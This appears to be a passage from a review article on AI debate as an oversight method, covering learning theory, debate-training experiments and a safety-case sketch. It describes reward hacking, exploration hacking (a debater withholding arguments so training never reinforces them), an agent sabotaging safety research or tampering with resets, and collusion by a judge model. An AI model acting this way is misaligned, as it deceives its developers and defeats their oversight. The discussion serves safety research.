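A separate line of theory covers how players learn a game by playing it repeatedly. Its main measure is regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed strategy would have earned over the same rounds. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Debate is a hard case for most learning methods because they have to consider every possible move, and a player sending a 1,000-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to choose from. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that players don't have to do this if they have a smooth optimisation oracle. This routine takes the opponent's past moves, adds random noise to the value of every possible reply, and returns the best one. A player who uses it has an expected regret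 of at most a constant times √(T ln N) after T rounds with N possible moves.

For 1,000-bit messages, ln N is about 693. If we ignore the constant, the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after roughly 69,000 rounds. Reaching 1/160, the margin in the payoff example, takes about 18 million rounds, which is a large number but far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The noise is essential because an older lower bound shows that, if the routine returns the exact best reply, no efficient method can guarantee regret much below √N, which here is 2⁵⁰⁰. Chen, Chen and their colleagues also ran small debates between language models, and adding noise improved the outcome in some settings.

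The weak point in applying this result is the oracle, which has to find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages. That is most of what developers hope training will teach a model to do. A language model can often find a good reply, but nobody has proved that it finds the best one.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the strategies a player used during training, but developers normally deploy the last one. In rock–paper–scissors, two players who each keep switching to beat the other's last move can cycle forever. Their average play may settle at one third for each move, even though neither player ever uses a strategy of choosing the three moves with equal probability.

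Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) prove related results in *The Hidden Game Problem*. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* summarises both works as treating debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs and assuming that the answer at equilibrium is correct. They therefore address whether debaters can reach an equilibrium, but rely on the debate theorems to show that it is honest.

### Learning what the judge accepts

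*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues) argues that existing debate theory has mostly dealt with checking that a model computes the right answers, and has neglected how to teach it to do so. The theorems also assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas in training they have to work this out from the judge's verdicts.

They also object to PSPACE as a model of superhuman ability. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard conjecture, a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If so, no AI system is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone of PSPACE problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature.

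Irving and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. It applies more strongly to the 2018 theorem than to the later protocols, whose honest debaters have limited computing power. But those protocols don't specify how a debater learns to predict the judge either.

In the new model, questions arrive one at a time. Alice proposes an answer, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge actually uses. They see only the verdict, never the correct answer. The theorems concern how often Alice's answer is wrong.

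One result concerns what Bob should try to achieve. Suppose the same question comes up in every round and Alice has two arguments, one sound and one hollow. The judge rules correctly whatever Bob says if she uses the sound argument, but adopts whichever answer Bob gives if she uses the hollow one. Alice starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after a loss.

Bob can't beat a correct answer backed by a sound argument, so in the worst case he loses every round whatever he does. If his goal is to minimise his worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, including always agreeing with Alice. One time in four, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the hollow argument. If Bob always agrees with her, she then wins every round and never corrects the mistake.

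Lechner and colleagues propose measuring Bob by his regret instead, which here counts only the rounds he lost but could have won. He then has to refute Alice whenever he can, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In general, Alice's mistakes can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Ordinary training may already avoid the failure, because rewarding Bob for each win gives him a reason to refute Alice whenever he can.

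### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Lechner and colleagues also give a case in which opposed debaters can fail even if both minimise their worst-case regret. One question recurs, such as whether a client's contracts may include a particular clause, and the judge announces the right answer each time, whatever the debaters say. Every other question is new, and the right answer to each is no. Alice has two arguments for that answer, but only one will survive Bob's reply, and she can't predict which.

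If every question is new, Alice will lose half of the rounds on average, whatever she does, so her worst-case regret is half the number of rounds. She would do no worse by this measure if she ignored the judge and made a new guess each time the recurring question came up, so that strategy counts as optimal. But if only the recurring question comes up, an Alice who uses it is wrong half the time, however long training lasts.

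If the debaters cooperate to reduce wrong answers, they make at most one mistake. They answer no to every new question and learn the answer to the recurring one the first time the judge announces it.

The theorem shows that, in such cases, minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee that opposing debaters learn. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that learning is impossible, but the example doesn't prove this. An Alice who remembers what the judge said about the recurring question also has the lowest possible worst-case regret, and she makes no mistakes on it after the first.

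Assuming that the debaters cooperate also leaves out part of the training problem. Both debaters aim to give correct answers, but a developer can't simply reward correct answers, because nobody sees them during training. A developer who already had two models trained to do this would have much less need for debate. Lechner and colleagues treat the pair as a single learning algorithm, which is reasonable for studying how much information the verdicts contain.

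### How wrong verdicts multiply

Debaters who learn from verdicts also learn from the judge's mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that this can be much worse than learning from an answer key that contains a few errors.

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. If the answer is yes, exactly one of 200 arguments will convince the judge, and the debaters don't know which. If the answer is no, none will. Each debater can try one argument per round, so a cooperating pair can try all 200 in 100 rounds. If Alice alternates between answering yes and no during those rounds, she makes 50 mistakes and then knows the answer.

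Now suppose the judge wrongly says no the first ten times a debater uses the convincing argument. The debaters can't tell this from a case where the answer really is no, so they have to keep retrying all 200 arguments. With any learning method, Alice gives about 500 or more wrong answers on average over 2,000 rounds, or about a quarter of her answers, even though at most ten of the judge's verdicts (0.5%) are wrong.

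In general, if a problem takes at least d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes to the order of kd. The paper also gives a method for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. When a learner instead sees an answer key directly and k of its answers are wrong, the best methods make about k mistakes plus a smaller term, so the learner's error rate approaches the key's over time. With debate, the learner's error rate may stay many times higher than the judge's.

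In another example, with a perfect judge, the debaters would make fewer than nine mistakes on average. If the judge rules wrongly in a third of the rounds, the right answer can appear in exactly half of the verdicts, and Alice can then do no better than guess.

These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. The example with 200 arguments also assumes that a debater can't learn about one argument from how the judge treated similar ones, which a language model can do. But a shared blind spot would make a judge reject the same sound argument repeatedly during training, so the example is less artificial than it seems.

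### An attempt to train prover–estimator debate

Guan and Hou made the most direct attempt so far to train debaters on a protocol with a proof. They used the prover–estimator format to debate whether particular answers to reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY were correct. The debaters, Alice and Bob, started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. Two much stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judgement oracle.

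Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every round and Alice in every fifth, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend. They trained Bob to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the oracle's answer. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without improving. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and she behaved almost exactly like the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% even though he could see the passage.

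Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusions that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with the way language models learn and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Alice barely changed during training, so it is also hard to see how she could have learned a degenerate strategy that exploited the estimator, as they say the debaters did. The simplest explanation for the failure is that the models were too weak to split a claim sensibly, so training had nothing useful to reinforce. Guan and Hou list model size among their limitations.

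The experiment also differed from the protocol in a way that matters for the theorem. Guan and Hou trained Bob on oracle labels for the subclaims instead of giving him the negative of Alice's reward. In a real application nobody would have those labels, since the subclaims above the leaves may be too hard to judge. Training on the labels should have made Bob's task easier, so his failure to improve is some evidence that assigning probabilities to claims in ordinary language is hard for small models.

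They tried to meet the stability condition by checking each leaf several times and taking the majority verdict. Repeated checks make the oracle less noisy, but stability depends on how the subclaims combine, and Alice could still combine them badly.

The experiment didn't test obfuscation either. The debates were short, no argument contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and Guan and Hou did not measure whether Alice was hiding one. They suggest that future work start with leaves that a program can check, and train Bob on good subclaims before he faces a changing opponent. They would add deep arguments with hidden flaws only once training is stable.

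### Training larger models with a critic

Larger models have learned from simpler forms of debate. The first experiments with language models mostly tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. An earlier paper by Kenton's group (2024) had mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge.

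The 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind studied what happens over a long period of training. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is right. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both Alice and Bob. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed throughout training. It votes eight times on each solution, and if six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where it replaced the judge.

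Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. An overseer who looked only at her reward would have thought training was going well. With Bob, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| How the researchers trained Alice | Highest accuracy on new problems |
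|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up afterwards. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy holds up if they run it past that point.

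The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but may also have kept Bob from explaining some real errors properly.

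In these early runs, Alice's reward would have been close to zero however good her solutions were. In the runs without Bob, her reward was high even as her solutions got worse. Her reward was informative about the quality of her solutions only when the two sides were well matched. The same difficulty affects how to read the payoff in prover–estimator debate.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the model to behave in a misaligned way before training it. Accuracy still rose during training, and it peaked higher with debate than without. This is encouraging, but a model that follows a bad instruction until training rewards something else is an easier case than one that avoids certain behaviour to keep training from reinforcing it.

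Other recent results are less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way with a Qwen model and found that Alice became more accurate while Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms. The model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning before it answered. Kenton and colleagues think this may partly explain the difference. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling several replies and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against its opponent added little.

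The value of longer debates is also unclear. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that judges did as well with a single critique as with a full exchange of rebuttals. In the DeepMind experiment, letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for using a weaker judge. Rebuttals may matter more once training has taught both debaters to exploit the judge.

Most of this work uses models as judges, so it may not predict how training with human judges would go. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds the difference its title describes. People may therefore give debaters a better training signal than these experiments suggest, but nobody could collect as many human verdicts as such training needs.

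A related method is already in use on a large scale. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models in mathematical reasoning by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. Li and colleagues cite this work as a sign that debate-like training is useful, but they do not claim that any debate theorem covers it.

None of these experiments trained debaters on a protocol exactly as a theorem describes it:

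| Experiment | What the researchers trained | Main difference from the proven protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | Small models as prover and estimator | Bob learns from oracle labels, and the payments differ |
| Kenton and colleagues | One large model as solver and critic | Nobody splits the claim, and the judge assesses a whole solution |
| Wells and colleagues | A mid-sized model as solver and critic | The same |
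| Elasky and colleagues | Nothing | The debaters argue freely, and the critic may agree with the solver |

The sampling protocol may be the easiest to try next. If a program plays Bob, developers need to train only one model and don't have to keep two players evenly matched. They would still need an Alice that can split a claim into subclaims that settle it, which Guan and Hou's models could not do.

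## Which premises of a safety argument the proofs supply

To rely on a debate theorem, a developer has to connect it to claims about a particular AI system and the work it does. Buhl and colleagues made the fullest attempt so far in May 2025. They sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their sketch covers a hypothetical system, and where evidence did not yet exist, they described what developers would need. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

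### A research agent in an offline data centre

The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company, including research on AI safety. The danger is that it sabotages this work, for example by faking data. Developers send a question to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works on it for about 12 hours, doing what would take people a week or two, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

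Before using the agent, the developers train it by debate. Buhl and colleagues argue that this gives a sound training signal under three conditions:

- The debaters do not hold back good arguments during training.
- The debate protocol does not reward obfuscated arguments.
- Human judges reliably reward correct answers.

If the developers keep training the agent by debate while they use it, its error rate should stay low. A low error rate is enough for safety if a few errors can't do serious harm. In a post about the sketch, UK AISI calls getting the training signal right "outer alignment" and getting a model that keeps acting accordingly "inner alignment".

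The formal version makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

### What the theorems support

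The sketch requires a debate proof in two places. One is the claim that training reached equilibrium, which can be true only if models of realistic size can play the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues would accept a proof that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. The prover–estimator theorem only partly provides this, because its bound on Bob's computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split and, if ρ is above 1, with the number of splits.

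The other premise that needs a proof is that the agent rarely errs at equilibrium. Developers would need to prove that its answers match those of M, the full computation that debate is meant to shorten. In the sketch, M works through every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge on each branch. The prover–estimator theorem, unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote, now establishes this for stable arguments, on average over a distribution of questions.

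Developers then have to show that M itself usually gives true answers. Buhl and colleagues offer theoretical arguments that working through a tree of claims leads to the truth, but they point out two weaknesses. Researchers may know some things only from experience, such as which project looks promising, and be unable to defend them step by step. A false claim can also survive if a debater uses a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination would expose this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it.

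Evidence about the judges has to come from experiments. Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates, comparing the rulings with correct answers where these are known and checking for known biases where they aren't. They expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. In the sketch, a model stands in for the human judges, so developers also need evidence that it predicts people accurately. A capable model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

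In the discussion of the UK AISI post, Wei Dai worried that debaters would ask judges questions that people have never considered before. People can often answer such questions only through slow philosophical reasoning. Irving replied that debaters could at least argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgement is reliable. He compared this to using Newtonian physics only where people have tested it. The drawback is that AI systems might know a better theory that people couldn't use.

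The sketch leaves the evidence for stability blank. Buhl and colleagues were not yet sure how to show that small changes in the subclaims do not change M's answers.

The evidence that training reached equilibrium is also incomplete. If further training brings smaller and smaller gains and the outputs look reasonable, the debaters have probably reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. Buhl and colleagues argue that training could find a global equilibrium in reasonable time by citing a result about games small enough that every strategy can be listed in a table. They call this weak evidence, since a debate has far too many strategies to list.

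### Exploration guarantees

Debaters can also stop improving because they avoid certain arguments on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose Bob knows that a popular test of whether AI models are honest has a serious flaw. He could win many debates by pointing it out, but training would then reinforce the objection, and human researchers would learn about the flaw. If he never mentions it, training can't reinforce the objection. His win rate levels off at, say, 50% instead of 60%, and his training record looks like that of a debater who has run out of better arguments.

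An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters are not giving up substantial reward in this way. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain one and call this a major gap. One of the ideas they list is to have a trusted model write many critiques and keep the best. If its win rate rises from 45% with one attempt to 55% with the best of 64, a modest search can find better arguments. It would then be suspicious if a stronger Bob stayed at 50% through long training.

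Another possible test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. The test is unreliable if Bob is also holding back, which is a real possibility when both are copies of one model. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will need new ways to examine what happens inside a model.

They consider this problem easier to define than scheming detection, because developers would only have to find out whether the model could have earned more reward, without interpreting its intentions.

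A commenter on the UK AISI post objected that, in the worst case, this could be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Suppose a model knows a secret password that developers could check but would never guess. Neither ordinary training nor the best of 64 attempts by a trusted model would find it. A method guaranteed to make the model reveal the password would also have to make it share anything else it knew that people could verify. The commenter thought developers could handle some less extreme cases at some levels of capability.

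The same commenter expected that more training would always make debaters somewhat better. Developers would then have no clear sign that the debaters were close enough to equilibrium for the error bound to apply.

### When single errors are tolerable

The sketch uses Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting. Let h be the most damage one decision can do, and k the number of decisions the agent makes before developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if hk is small compared with everything at stake. If the training signal is perfect, the agent's total loss over T decisions then exceeds an aligned system's by at most a constant times hk√T.

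Suppose the agent chooses settings for small experiments. A bad choice wastes at most $100 of computing time, and developers retrain the agent after every 50 choices, so they can lose at most $5,000 before correcting it. If we ignore the constant factor, the average loss is at most $50 per choice over 10,000 choices, and $5 over a million. But if a single decision could let the agent copy itself out of the data centre, the situation would not be low-stakes, because retraining afterwards might come too late.

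Buhl and colleagues argue that the research agent would have to take a certain number of bad actions to sabotage a paper without being caught, and that an agent with a low error rate is unlikely to take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. If the bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in five million.

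However, an agent with the same 1% average could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, sabotaging a third of its papers. UK AISI recognises this difficulty in its research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed, but an advanced model might choose where to make them.

Under the sketch, developers would also hold debates on the agent's individual actions, and would use a finished paper only if it passed several debates in a row. These checks help only if judges can recognise the errors. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from continuing its sabotage in the next run, but the agent might tamper with the reset. It might also coordinate with later copies without communicating, because they are all the same model. Holland and colleagues found in September 2026 that honest play within the rules does not rule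 out every unwanted effect of a debate, even when no answer is false.

One of the sketch's authors agreed in the discussion that the low-stakes claim was the sketch's weakest part, because the agent might persuade people to abandon the safeguards or interfere with its own training. According to the UK AISI post, the claim probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems, the team hopes developers could apply something like continued training to proposed actions before the agent takes any of them, but is far from confident this would work.

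### The evidence available for each premise

The following table breaks the argument into seven premises and gives the kind of evidence that developers could get for each.

| Premise | Status | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is valid | Proved | Anyone can check the proof, although the first published prover–estimator theorem was wrong |
| The task has a stable decomposition | Testable without an answer key | Changing subclaim answers can reveal instability; for a simple combining rule, a program can calculate the sensitivity |
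| The debater knows the subclaim answers | Testable only on tasks with known answers | Elsewhere, contradictions reveal ignorance, but consistent answers can still be wrong |
| Training came near equilibrium | Testable without an answer key, but only to disprove it | Finding a much better strategy disproves it; failing to find one does not confirm it |
| The opponent was strong enough | Proved if a program correctly plays Bob in the sampling protocol; otherwise testable only on tasks with known answers | A stronger new Bob can expose a weak one, but a failure to train a stronger one proves little |
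| Judges are right on leaves | Testable only on tasks with known answers | Elsewhere, a disagreement shows that somebody is wrong, but judges who agree may share a mistake |
| Behaviour carries over to deployment | Untested | None of the debate-training experiments described so far continued into deployment |

If the decomposition is unstable or the debater doesn't know the subclaim answers, the only resulting error is that the protocol rejects some true answers. If any of the other five premises is false, the overseer may trust false answers.

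The theorem is only one of those five premises, so even complete certainty about it leaves a lot of doubt about the whole argument. If a developer were 90% confident in each of the other four, and they could fail independently, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer would have to be almost 99% confident in each premise.

The safety case is therefore fragile in the sense the theorems define, because a single false premise can overturn it. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with other arguments, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. This makes the conclusion more reliable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. It helps less against a model that hides what it knows in debates and behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

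Evidence from tasks with known answers also has to carry over to tasks without them. Sandwiching, a common test, measures whether a person working with a model can match someone with more expertise. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may also be unusually easy for the oversight method, in which case the test would miss the failures that matter most.

### The case for starting with theory

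Researchers who favour theory argue that experiments on today's models can't give enough confidence about much stronger ones. Ideally, developers would prove that a particular model will behave safely on every possible input, but UK AISI thinks this may be unachievable. Its alignment team therefore looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will meet a stated standard given enough resources, such as training time and good human data. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, divides the work between theorists, who prove that debaters at equilibrium are honest, and experimenters, who show that training has come close to equilibrium.

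Proofs can also rule out approaches before anyone spends money on them. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI wants theorists to find out when an oversight method has good equilibria, when it is provably impossible, and how large its errors can be. The lower limit that Li and colleagues proved for black-box judgement is an example, since no amount of training can get around it. The institute also says every current debate protocol is insufficient in some way.

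Researchers can use theory to identify measurements that don't require anyone to check superhuman work. For example, if a proof shows that an oversight method works whenever arguments are stable, researchers can measure stability directly. UK AISI proposes changing subclaims slightly to see whether conclusions change, and building a collection of debates to find out whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice. It also wants researchers to train models to hold back deliberately, then test which methods can detect or prevent this behavior.

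In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which works on alignment theory, had formed a nonprofit called Sequent. Irving and Pfau were on the founding team. The organisation later renamed itself Resolution and announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to show, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. It plans to pursue both theory and experiments, and says all of these projects could fail.

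Irving, now its chief scientist, explained his view in an interview that Reed recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026. He described theory as one of several ways to study systems that don't exist yet. He said current models become less accurate after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments with these models may therefore miss problems that appear only in longer debates.

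Irving's distrust of generalisation comes partly from working on Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind model. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models might generalise better. Irving agreed that this may be true, but said developers shouldn't rely on it as much as they do.

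Irving expects AI systems to speed up theory more easily than experiments, because a computer can check a proof, though it can't check whether the proof's definitions fit real judges and models. He also said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent model.

### The case for starting with experiments

Researchers who favour experiments can point to the history of debate research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments were "found first in empirics", in debates between people about physics, although he and others had raised the general problem earlier.

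Experiments have also depended on practical conditions that no debate theorem includes. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques, and they cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players learning at once. They also tried training the critic with an answer key, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy and too resistant to changing its verdict. The theorems assume a judge who rules correctly on a small question, so they don't cover how readily a judge changes its verdict after a good criticism.

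Kenton and colleagues say their results make them more optimistic that debate training is feasible. They call for ways to balance the game that don't restrict what the critic can say. Brown-Cohen, who led the work on prover–estimator debate, also co-authored the paper on this experiment, so the two approaches don't come from separate groups of researchers.

Developers can also learn about an existing model by testing it directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed instances of such sabotage, which is close to the danger in the debate sketch. The result is useful evidence about those models in those situations, but it does not cover sabotage that the evaluators couldn't recognise, which is the kind that debate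 is meant to expose.

Some critics object to the safety-case format itself. According to Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues share some of this concern but want better safety cases rather than none. They argue that many AI safety cases justify a finished system on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, make a plane safe through decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of their argument.

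This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, because its main evidence concerns how developers train the agent. But the sketch starts after the model's initial training and says little about earlier decisions. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when development begins and keep revising it until they retire the system. On that approach, a debate theorem could help developers choose a training method, but they would have to keep looking for evidence against the theorem's premises as long as they used the system.
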